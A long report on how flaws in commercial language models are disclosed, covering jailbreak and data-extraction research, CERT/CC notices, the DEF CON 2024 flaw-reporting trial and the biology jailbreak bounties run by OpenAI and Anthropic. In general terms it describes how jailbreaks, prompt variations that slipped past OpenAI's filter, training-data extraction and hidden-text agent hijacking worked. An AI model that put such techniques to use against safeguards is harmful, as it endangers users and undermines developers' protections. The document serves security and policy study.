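OpenAI has publicly confirmed one use of the channel, which is to share information about "adversarial distillation" and has little to do with jailbreaks. In adversarial distillation, a developer collects answers from a rival's model in bulk, against the rival's terms of service, and trains its own model on them. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing this information through the Forum to detect these attempts, identify who was behind them and block them, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so much of the account relies on unnamed sources.

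This is decent evidence that the channel works. It is weaker evidence about how freely companies share flaws, because they have much more to gain from catching copiers than from reporting jailbreaks in their own models. One unnamed person told the reporters that US officials estimate copying costs billions of dollars in annual profit.

Distillation does affect safety because, as Meserole told Congress, it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and anybody can misuse such a copy once a developer releases it openly. Even so, the Hindustan Times reported that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared about distillation. Their caution is understandable, since they would be acting together against competitors that undercut their prices.

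### What the Forum could publish

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed what members had disclosed about the agreement. It found details of implementation and use "unclear" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forum has since claimed in its May brief that shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, a claim it did not make in its February update. But it has not named any of these improvements or published how many reports were shared or how long fixes take.

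In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum says that the AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The report's page on information sharing has no such figures, only the date of the agreement, the three categories and a sentence about future plans.

The Forum defends confidentiality as necessary for trust. It argues in the May brief that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to regulators, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Some of the material is also too dangerous to publish, and naming the company whose model failed a particular test could show attackers which model to target.

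These are good reasons to keep the contents and the names private, but weaker reasons to withhold combined totals for all six companies. The companies would need to agree on how to count reports, because a collection of a thousand jailbreak prompts could count as one report or a thousand. The typical time to fix a flaw would be more informative, but attackers might learn from it how long a jailbreak stays useful after one company has blocked it. A count of the reports that led to a change would carry little of that risk, as it would for Anthropic's pilot.

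In March 2025, the Forum proposed sorting the results of tests of models' biology knowledge into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. Sorting the records of its own information-sharing channel in the same way would be a modest step. In AI Frontiers, researchers Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write that they want members to use the channel heavily and publish information on how much they use it.

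### Outside the circle

Developers that don't belong to the Forum may miss warnings about flaws in their own models. If a jailbreak works on seven companies' models and six of the companies block it, the seventh becomes the obvious target. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which has never been a member, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with industry partners. Chinese developers are also outside the Forum, including DeepSeek, which members accuse of copying their models. Few members would want to send DeepSeek working jailbreaks, and export rules might forbid some of that sharing.

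The membership criteria make this harder to solve. Requiring a record of safety work is sensible when members will handle dangerous material, but developers with weak safeguards are the least likely to qualify and probably the most in need of help. The pilot with non-members could address this by offering warnings without full membership. Several groups have proposed an independent clearinghouse, which could do the same.

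Independent researchers have no access to the channel. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member may never find out whether it told the other five. She also can't learn whether the members already knew about the technique, which might have saved her weeks of work. If she submitted the finding through a bug bounty, she may have signed an NDA, and AI Frontiers reports that it can be unclear whether these NDAs allow researchers to tell other affected companies. The company could then be free to share her jailbreak with its competitors while she is unsure whether she may.

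## Researchers reporting flaws shared by several companies' models, 2023 to 2025

Researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models usually have to warn each company themselves. Between 2023 and 2025 a handful of academic teams did so, and each had to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. In 2025 CERT/CC acted as an intermediary, passing jailbreak reports to seven companies as it would reports of a faulty software library.

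Several of the academics worked at Google DeepMind, so some of the warnings went from Google's staff to its competitors. But the academics published their findings, along with a short record of whom they had told. The Frontier Model Forum's members have published less about the reports they exchange.

### A few days' notice

On 27 July 2023, the day after Anthropic announced its pilot, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published an automated way of producing jailbreaks, which it had developed on openly available models. According to the university's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team hadn't set out to attack commercial chatbots, but one member tried the jailbreaks on ChatGPT, and the researchers were surprised that they worked. They also worked, less reliably, on Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

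Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, but they gave no dates. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so those three companies had at most a few days' notice.

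The companies' replies to Metz were polite and vague. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was always working to make its models more robust. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Google pointed to the guardrails it had already built into Bard. Wired's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that each company had blocked the published examples but not the wider class of attack.

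Zou and colleagues had thought their examples would probably stop working, but they didn't know whether or how anyone could fix the underlying problem. They held back some of the jailbreaks, according to Metz, but they released their code, so a competent reader could produce new ones.

The researchers defended full publication by arguing that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team would have found it eventually. People were also sharing plenty of handmade jailbreaks in 2023, so one more source of them added little harm. These are reasonable arguments for publishing, but weaker ones for publishing within days. Waiting another two or three weeks would have hurt the researchers very little and might have given the companies time to build something broader than a block on particular strings.

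### Ninety days for ChatGPT

A different team, with two of the same members, gave OpenAI much longer. The team's post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely while working on an unrelated paper. On 31 July the team realised that the model was printing passages from its training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later.

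In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported a technique for extracting memorised training data from the model behind ChatGPT. Every model the team had studied memorised some of its training data, so in that sense the weakness was common to the whole industry, but the technique worked on no other commercial model they tried. They therefore gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models in the study, including Mistral, Falcon and Meta's LLaMA.

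The 90-day embargo kept private what the behaviour meant, but the behaviour itself was already public. Nasr and colleagues mention in a footnote that several other researchers came across it in early August, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter, weeks before OpenAI received the draft. None of them realised that the text was training data. Engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, had found a related oddity in April and written about it that summer.

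By the end of 2023, OpenAI had responded with a filter that refused the kind of prompt described in the paper, but it didn't catch everything. Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data*, written by lawyers, reports that the technique still extracted some training data when they tried it in December. In January, Dropbox's engineers found a variation that passed the filter and also worked on GPT-4, which the original paper had not covered.

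Dropbox reported the variation on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI asked it to wait 90 days before publishing. By 29 January the filter was blocking the new prompts as well. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish on 19 March, five weeks before the 90 days were due to end (Breitenbach and Wood, *Bye Bye Bye*, 2024).

OpenAI widened its filter in five days, so it's hard to see why it didn't build a wider one in the first 90. The company may have spent that time on the memorisation itself, but it has published no account of what it did. The repair also depended heavily on an attentive customer. Dropbox found the gap during a routine security review of its own products, and a firm without a research team would have had little chance of noticing it.

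Nasr's team had warned of this outcome in their post. They distinguished an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A firewall that rejects one known malicious command still leaves the database open to others. Similarly, they wrote, OpenAI could easily block their prompt, but ChatGPT would still have memorised its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team's later conference paper, describes two attacks that recover such data, where the 2023 paper described one for ChatGPT.

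### A change to the interface

The most careful of these disclosures was *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). It showed that an ordinary paying customer could work out a small part of a commercial model's weights and a measure of its size that the developer had kept confidential.

According to the web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known of the method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a working version in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that weren't vulnerable, in case someone found a variation that affected them.

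They also got OpenAI's permission before testing. OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct and had the researchers delete the data afterwards. The researchers ran the attack only on OpenAI's models because they didn't have permission to run it on any others. They published the sizes of some older models that OpenAI had since retired, but at OpenAI's request they withheld the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in use. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which probably helped.

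Google changed its interface after the 90 days had passed, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out on 11 March. The researchers seem to have waited a few days past the deadline so that both changes would be in place. The companies seem to have needed the deadline to act, although neither has explained its timing.

Google and OpenAI restricted the use of two features together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. No other academic case came as close to a real fix. The attack depended on an optional feature of the interface, so the companies could limit it without retraining their models. They also had a stronger motive than usual, since the information at risk was their own. Anthropic had never offered that feature and was never vulnerable.

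The change stopped some customers' programs from working. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had relied on the old behaviour for legitimate work asked how to get around the restriction. A software patch can also break things, but customers can usually postpone installing it.

On 14 March, three days after Carlini and colleagues' paper, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, estimated the withheld number at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the estimate, but their discovery suggests that a longer embargo would have protected very little. Carlini and colleagues cite the discovery as evidence that attackers could have found the flaw too.

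### What the waiting achieved

A more recent disclosure with the same 90-day period achieved much less. In August 2025 a team from Stanford and Yale found that it could get four companies' models to reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September and reports acknowledgements from all but xAI. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed the affected Claude model from its chat app by late November, but companies routinely retire old models, and the paper does not connect the removal to the team's notification.

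| Flaw | Found | Companies told | Published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that transfer between models | Not stated | The same week, by press accounts | 27 July 2023 | Companies blocked the published examples |
| Training data in ChatGPT | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | OpenAI added a filter, then widened it after a further report |
| Hidden details of commercial models | October 2023 | December 2023 | 11 March 2024 | Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces |
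| Copyrighted books in four models | August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | No repair reported; still worked on some systems |

The length of the embargo explains little about why these outcomes differed. Three of the teams waited about 90 days, and the results were a restricted interface, a filter with a gap, and no visible repair. It mattered more whether the company could block the attack without changing the model. Ahmed and colleagues took their deadline from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in ordinary software, where 90 days is normally enough to write and test a patch. Nobody has shown that 90 days is the right period for a model, where a filter may take days and a lasting repair may need a new round of training, if it's possible at all.

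A fixed deadline is still useful when no repair is coming, because it stops a company from keeping a report private indefinitely. Ahmed and colleagues could publish without a reply from xAI. The public then learned which companies' models had the problem and that some still had it after three months.

### Seven vendors, one coordinator

All four teams handled their own correspondence with the companies. That's feasible for academics who know people there, but much harder for someone working alone. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers with a flaw affecting several developers repeatedly asked them where to report it, and that the answer was often several systems with different requirements. They also found that few AI researchers had heard of coordinators like CERT/CC.

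Dave Kuszmar first used CERT/CC to report a jailbreak that affected only ChatGPT. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that the centre notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. They reported that OpenAI had mitigated it and included a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson thanking the finder.

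Kuszmar next reported a jailbreak that worked on eight companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. Jacob Liddle reported a different one that worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC combined the two reports into one notice, VU#667211, published on 25 April 2025 as *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

CERT/CC runs such cases on a web platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). Staff open a case from the finder's report and invite a security contact at each vendor. Those who join can read the report, discuss it with the finder and the other vendors, or write to CERT/CC privately. Each vendor can record whether the flaw affects its product, add a statement for publication, and see a draft of the public notice.

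For this notice, two finders, seven vendors and CERT/CC used a shared case instead of exchanging separate emails. A shared case also lets a vendor see that its competitors have the same problem, which is hard to learn from a private email.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It didn't notify Meta until 18 March, or X, for the Grok chatbot, until 8 April, 17 days before publication. The notice doesn't explain the delays. It lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but doesn't include Microsoft among the vendors CERT/CC contacted. CERT/CC may have reached Microsoft some other way, or may have assumed that OpenAI would deal with it, since Copilot used OpenAI's models.

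#### What the public could learn from the notice

CERT/CC's notice named the affected chatbots, described each jailbreak in general terms, and listed the kinds of harmful material someone could obtain, such as instructions for making weapons or malware. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was greater because the same wording worked on so many services. It didn't publish the prompts, specify the model versions, or give any success rates.

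The notice doesn't make clear which vendors responded. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the individual vendor entries include a statement only from DeepSeek. The other six are marked "Unknown", with a note that CERT/CC has received no statement.

The January notice suggests an explanation. CERT/CC's entry for OpenAI there also shows no statement, even though the spokesperson's words appear a few lines above it. Apparently, a vendor that answers by email or through its press office leaves its official entry blank. Some of the six may well have replied, but a reader can't find out which ones did, or which of them changed anything.

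DeepSeek replied on 27 March that it had concluded the model made up the apparent confidential settings in the finder's report. Because it believed nothing had leaked, DeepSeek called this a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The company said it would keep improving its safeguards.

CERT/CC's notice on Kuszmar's jailbreak, VU#667211, names DeepSeek among the chatbots the jailbreak works on, but also records DeepSeek as "Not Affected". The two entries are compatible because DeepSeek disputed how the jailbreak was classified, not whether it worked. CERT/CC also publishes its notices in a format that security software can import. In that version of VU#667211, DeepSeek is the only vendor with a recorded status, and it is listed as not affected. A hospital that relied on the import to check its suppliers would find no affected products.

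### Does a jailbreak belong in a vulnerability system?

DeepSeek's answer is part of a wider disagreement. Google takes a similar position in its own reporting programme. Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts only three of its four categories of prompt attack as vulnerabilities and sends reports about harmful content to separate channels. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text also fits the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability poorly, and CERT/CC's April notice has a VU number but no CVE number.

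There are also practical objections to listing each attack. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told Metz that anyone could create "as many of these attacks as you want in a short amount of time". A list with an entry for each would quickly fill with jailbreaks that no longer worked, giving security staff who use it to decide what to patch more entries to ignore. They also couldn't do much about the jailbreaks that still worked, because only the developer can change the model.

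Supporters of inclusion can also quote Kolter, who compared the weakness to a buffer overflow, according to *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*. A buffer overflow is a software bug in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers have exploited such bugs in many ways for decades, and the security industry has kept recording individual cases despite their number.

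The comparison is limited because each buffer overflow is in a particular piece of code that someone can correct. With a model, it's unclear what an entry should describe. Most entries for individual working prompts would be out of date within weeks, while an entry for the underlying weakness would list nearly every chatbot and might never be closed. CERT/CC's earlier notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent was this broad. The two notices from 2025 describe a named technique on named products. This is probably the most workable level of detail, though a vendor can block the technique as reported and remain vulnerable to a close variant, as happened with OpenAI's filter.

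The case for inclusion is stronger for businesses that build on another company's model. Dropbox had good reason to want to know that OpenAI's filter had a gap, and a public, numbered record would help smaller customers who can't test for themselves. It would also let everyone refer to a jailbreak by the same number if it came back in a later version. But the April notice would have been much more useful to these customers if it had shown which vendors had made changes.

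The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on what the model can do. In 2023 Matt Fredrikson, another of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, thought the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable answers might not be especially severe. He was more worried about models that would run autonomous systems without human supervision. A jailbreak that makes such a model delete a customer's files meets even the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, and DeepSeek's distinction no longer excludes it.

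Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability matters more for record-keeping than for coordination. CERT/CC could warn the vendors without first getting them to agree that it does. Seven companies received the reports, including DeepSeek, Mistral and X, none of which belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

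## The DEF CON 2024 trial of flaw reports on an open model

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas looked for flaws in a language model and filed 200 reports. A panel judged the reports and paid for the good ones. The academic teams that warned OpenAI and Google already knew how to document a flaw convincingly. The organisers wanted to find out whether conference attendees could learn to do it, and how much work their reports would create for a developer.

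The event was a test of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed earlier that year.

### Judging a model against its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues thought security disclosure was too narrow for AI because it leaves out problems like bias. In their example, an auditor certifies a model as free of demographic bias, but the model turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. This isn't a vulnerability in the CVE programme's sense, because nobody has attacked anything, but the people affected still need to know and the developer should get a chance to fix it. Avijit Ghosh, one of the three researchers, said at the conference that there was no way to report flaws of this kind. He told Goldman (2024, *World’s biggest hacker fest spotlights AI’s soaring importance*) that someone who found a bug in a small startup's model could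 only post about it on Twitter.

Their proposal has no universal definition of a flaw. A flaw is unexpected behaviour outside the documented intent and scope of the particular model, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. (The later FLARE-AI definition is broader.)

The developer sets out the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The intent should include measurable claims where possible. For a malware detector, the developer might claim that it misses at most one malicious file in ten and wrongly flags at most one harmless file in a thousand. The scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, and nobody can report the problems on that list. The card has to cover the whole product, including any filters, because a model that produces hate speech may be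 part of a product that blocks it.

This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. Cattell and colleagues mention a Mistral model whose card is too sparse for the process to work, because the company meant the model as a base for other products. As a partial remedy, they suggest a "common use" clause, which would require the card to cover any purpose that enough people use the model for, even if the developer never intended it. They don't say how many people would be enough.

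A report contains a set of inputs and the outputs that the model should not have given. One bad output is usually not enough, but *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, makes an exception for egregious errors. It argues that a single case justified a public report when Google's image software labelled a Black person as a gorilla. The developer would keep the data from every accepted report and use it to check later models for the same flaw.

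If a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can argue the case in public. That works less well for AI, because the company may be the only one able to check the claim, and because a finder can make a model look worse than it is by selecting its worst answers. Cattell and colleagues therefore want an independent panel to hear appeals. The panel could examine confidential data withheld from the finder and recognise a flaw over the company's objections. They admit that this departs significantly from the CVE system, in which many vendors assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products.

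### Two days of judging

AI Village, the group that organises DEF CON's AI events, had run a larger exercise in 2023, a contest in which more than 2,000 people tried to get individual bad answers from models including GPT-4. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, it uncovered no unknown flaws. The 2024 exercise had one target, OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate filter called WildGuard.

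*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the organisers planned the trial in three months. They wrote a model card with few details and deliberately unachievable claims, so that participants would have plenty of flaws to find. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor from a table in the corner of the room.

The panel asked three questions about each report, which are set out in AI Village's *Rubric*:

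- Does it show a violation of the model card?
- Do published tests already cover this behaviour?
- Did the participant collect enough data, and collect it soundly?

Participants contradicting a published test needed stronger evidence than those reporting on an area that no test covered. The panel made the quickest checks first and sent most submissions back at that stage, usually because the participant had shown one more example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic.

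The panel changed the rules after half a day. It raised the bounty for a report that justified changing the card to $500, ten times the original amount, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the panel then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. People could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if the participant showed a general failure.

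McGregor and colleagues put the total paid at $7,400, from a pool of $10,000. DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*, published in February 2025, puts it at $7,850, paid to 48 people. Neither gives the number of accepted reports, but the payments limit how many could have earned the full $500 bounty. If all 48 people got at least $50, that accounts for $2,400 of the larger total and leaves $5,450. Raising a bounty from $50 to $500 costs another $450, so at most 12 of the 200 reports can have earned the full amount. The true number is probably lower, because the top earner's $2,350 included a $1,000 prize for his body of work.

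### A law that doesn't exist

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, who describes his win in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He began with a jailbreak, but after talking to an organiser he realised that he was supposed to attack the model card, not the model.

The card didn't mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked OLMo to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which doesn't exist. OLMo summarised it and supplied a bill number. He submitted eight prompts like this, with figures on how often each one worked. The panel replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, so he invented more legal documents and wrote another 12.

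A simplified calculation shows why the extra prompts matter. OLMo's card gave no failure rate for invented laws, so suppose it had claimed that the model recognises a fake at least 95% of the time. If that were true, someone who asked about 20 invented laws would still have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one made-up summary (1 minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). One made-up summary would therefore be almost no evidence against the claim, but four or more would be good evidence, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the claim were true.

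The number of prompts needed depends on how far the model falls short of the claim:

| Invented laws tried | Failures needed to reject the claim | Chance of that many if the true failure rate is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 13% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% | Over 99% |

Twenty prompts are more than enough to show a flaw in a model that fails half the time. Shea-Blymyer found that his prompts worked with high probability, so a sample of that size sufficed for his report. But if the model failed at twice the claimed rate, 20 prompts would usually not reveal the difference, and a tester would need closer to 200.

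These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which is why the panel wanted different prompts. Dustin Farley, the top earner, ran 20 prompts 25 times each for one of his reports. That gave him 500 answers, but a prompt that fails once may well fail nearly every time, and repeating it then adds little about how the model handles other prompts. The panel asked for more data. Farley concludes in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

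A participant could also have tried 100 prompts and reported only the worst 20. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could check for this. The panel spot-checked reports and found several whose arguments didn't match their data. A company that hosts its own model may have similar records, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC would have to get them from the company or the finder.

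### What changed in the model card

After Shea-Blymyer's report, the panel added a warning that OLMo may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified professional. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, so his report mainly exposed a gap in the model card rather than a danger the developer didn't know about.

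One of Farley's reports led to a more informative change. The panel had asked him to quote the claim he disputed and compare the stated failure rate with the one he observed. The revised card includes a warning that altering prompts in a certain way can reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%, which means the model can answer roughly three times as many of them. A business considering building on OLMo could use these figures.

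While reading the reports, the panel also found a mistake in its own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, but the panel had expected a stricter setting. The weaker setting made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. The participants couldn't have known this because nobody had told them how WildGuard and OLMo fitted together, which is a good reason for the card to cover the whole system.

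None of these changes to the card repaired the model. McGregor and colleagues expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. They also believe the legal disclaimer makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases invented by chatbots. That seems optimistic, because lawyers who don't check whether a case exists probably don't read model cards.

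They also recommend that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about some use of its model consider prohibiting that use, and train the model to refuse it. If a written prohibition were enough, a developer could resolve an awkward report by editing a document without changing the model.

### A friendly vendor and a short weekend

The trial's best evidence is about the judges' workload. They worked nonstop all weekend to assess the reports by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. Some reports required legal knowledge or the ability to tell whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. The 495 testers had fairly similar backgrounds, whereas the public would send a much wider range of reports about a popular chatbot.

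McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by the sender's record, as the bug bounty company Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. That would save time, but it might have excluded Farley, who did best. He was fairly new to language models and spent part of the first day asking the panel what a model card was, but by the end he had earned two of the $500 bounties.

He had a lot of help, though. He could ask questions at the judges' table, and one evening a reviewer happened to pass by when he needed advice. McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without this kind of contact. A company that receives reports by email would find such contact hard to provide.

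The Allen Institute had also volunteered, and its staff helped write the paper about the results. A company afraid of losing customers would have more reason to reject a report, which is why Cattell and colleagues wanted an independent panel. The trial did little to test that part of the proposal. AI Village's announcement promised independent experts to settle disputes, but under its guide for participants, *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, appeals went to the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues don't describe any appeal.

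The trial did not test an embargo either, because AI Village planned to publish every report and answer immediately after the event. That was reasonable for an open research model and bounties of $50 to $500, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a leading commercial model. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that what to disclose, when to disclose it and what the vendor must fix remain open questions.

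### Has anyone repeated it?

Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village and led the work on the proposal, was more pessimistic about public red teaming after the trial. In the *Almanack* he argued that public red teaming of AI models isn't possible at present, because the documentation of what they are supposed to do is fragmented and the tests behind it are inadequate. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported that DEF CON's organisers called for a system like the CVE list to track AI flaws.

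AI Village then announced a third exercise, for DEF CON 2025, which would instead pay bounties for showing that the tests behind a model card were incomplete or wrong. The change follows from the 2024 results, because comparing a model with a claimed refusal rate of 90% is of little use if the developer measured that rate with a poor test. AI Village has published no results for the 2025 exercise, and its announcement still describes it as about a month away. Its 2026 programme page lists nothing later. No public record shows that anyone else has repeated the 2024 method.

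Other large exercises have used different designs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. In one, 457 people enrolled to test three models in set scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. A month-long contest in spring 2025, run with the UK government's AI Security Institute, drew 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and the prizes came to $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025), which hosted the contest.

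Contests like these produce far more data than the 200 reports from DEF CON. But participants can win them without persuading a developer that its documentation is wrong, which most people at DEF CON found much harder than breaking the model. Developers still judge whether outsiders' reports are convincing in their commercial bug bounties, though mostly in private.

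## Private bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the channels other companies offer

In 2023, Anthropic's pilot had no obvious place for a university biologist who discovered that Claude would help with a biological weapon. By late 2026, such a biologist could apply to the company's bug bounty, which pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, or to a similar one at OpenAI, which pays up to $50,000. Both companies choose who takes part and require an NDA. As of August 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

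A researcher who doesn't want to sign an NDA can email the company and hope for an answer, or publish what she found. Either way, her testing may have broken the company's terms of use.

### How the biology bounties developed

Anthropic began with an invitation-only bounty for safety flaws in models it had already released. In the summer of 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. Participants tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Secrecy is easy to justify in that arrangement because the company can fix flaws before any customer uses the system.

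The next contest, which Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), raised the top reward to $25,000. Participants tested an unreleased version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks that extract information about CBRN weapons. When the contest ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a programme for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also started accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people found on social media and other public sites.

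OpenAI was slower to pay for jailbreaks. In mid-2024 it still told researchers, on its page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, that model safety issues didn't suit a bug bounty because they were not separate bugs that it could fix directly. It asked researchers to report them on a different form. A year later, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. For the GPT-5 contest that followed, OpenAI (2025) accepted applications for only three weeks.

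On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned its latest contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can now apply to OpenAI or Anthropic at any time, whereas those who found a jailbreak between the earlier contests had to wait for the next one.

### What the companies ask for

The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, and from OpenAI's July announcement. The wording of OpenAI's NDA comes from its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the contest that became the permanent programme.

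| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | By application, then invitation through the platform HackerOne | By application, with name, affiliation and experience |
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Models | The latest model and its live filters | GPT-5.6 onward |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 |
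| Smaller rewards | On a sliding scale | For partial success, at OpenAI's discretion |
| What a participant may reveal | That the programme exists and that she is in it | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or communications |

Once Anthropic accepts the biologist, it sends her a set of harmful biological questions and gives her free access to a version of the model similar to what customers use. She looks for one technique that gets the model to answer questions across the set. Anthropic then grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and decides the reward by its "sole criteria and discretion".

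OpenAI's target was more explicit in the GPT-5.5 contest. One prompt had to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The 2025 contests had ten questions. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it has a 33% chance of working on all five but only an 11% chance of working on all ten. A prompt that reliably worked on four of the five could still be very dangerous, but the researcher who found it would earn only whatever OpenAI chose to pay for a partial success.

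Both companies' current terms concern biology, although the programmes are often described as CBRN bounties. To qualify, someone with a jailbreak that produced good advice on a chemical or nuclear weapon would have to show that it also worked on the biological questions. A universal jailbreak would probably work on them, but a narrower one might not qualify for either programme.

### Reports that don't fit

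OpenAI also has public bounties. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which rules out many that would still be useful to a criminal. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns.

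For an ordinary security bug, even a critical one in a product like ChatGPT, OpenAI's usual base payment is at most $30,000, which is less than it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Exceptional security bugs can earn much more than either amount. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

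People who are not in Anthropic's bug bounty can report model safety problems to an email address the company published in 2024. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem but does not promise a reward, a reply or a fix.

#### Google's objections

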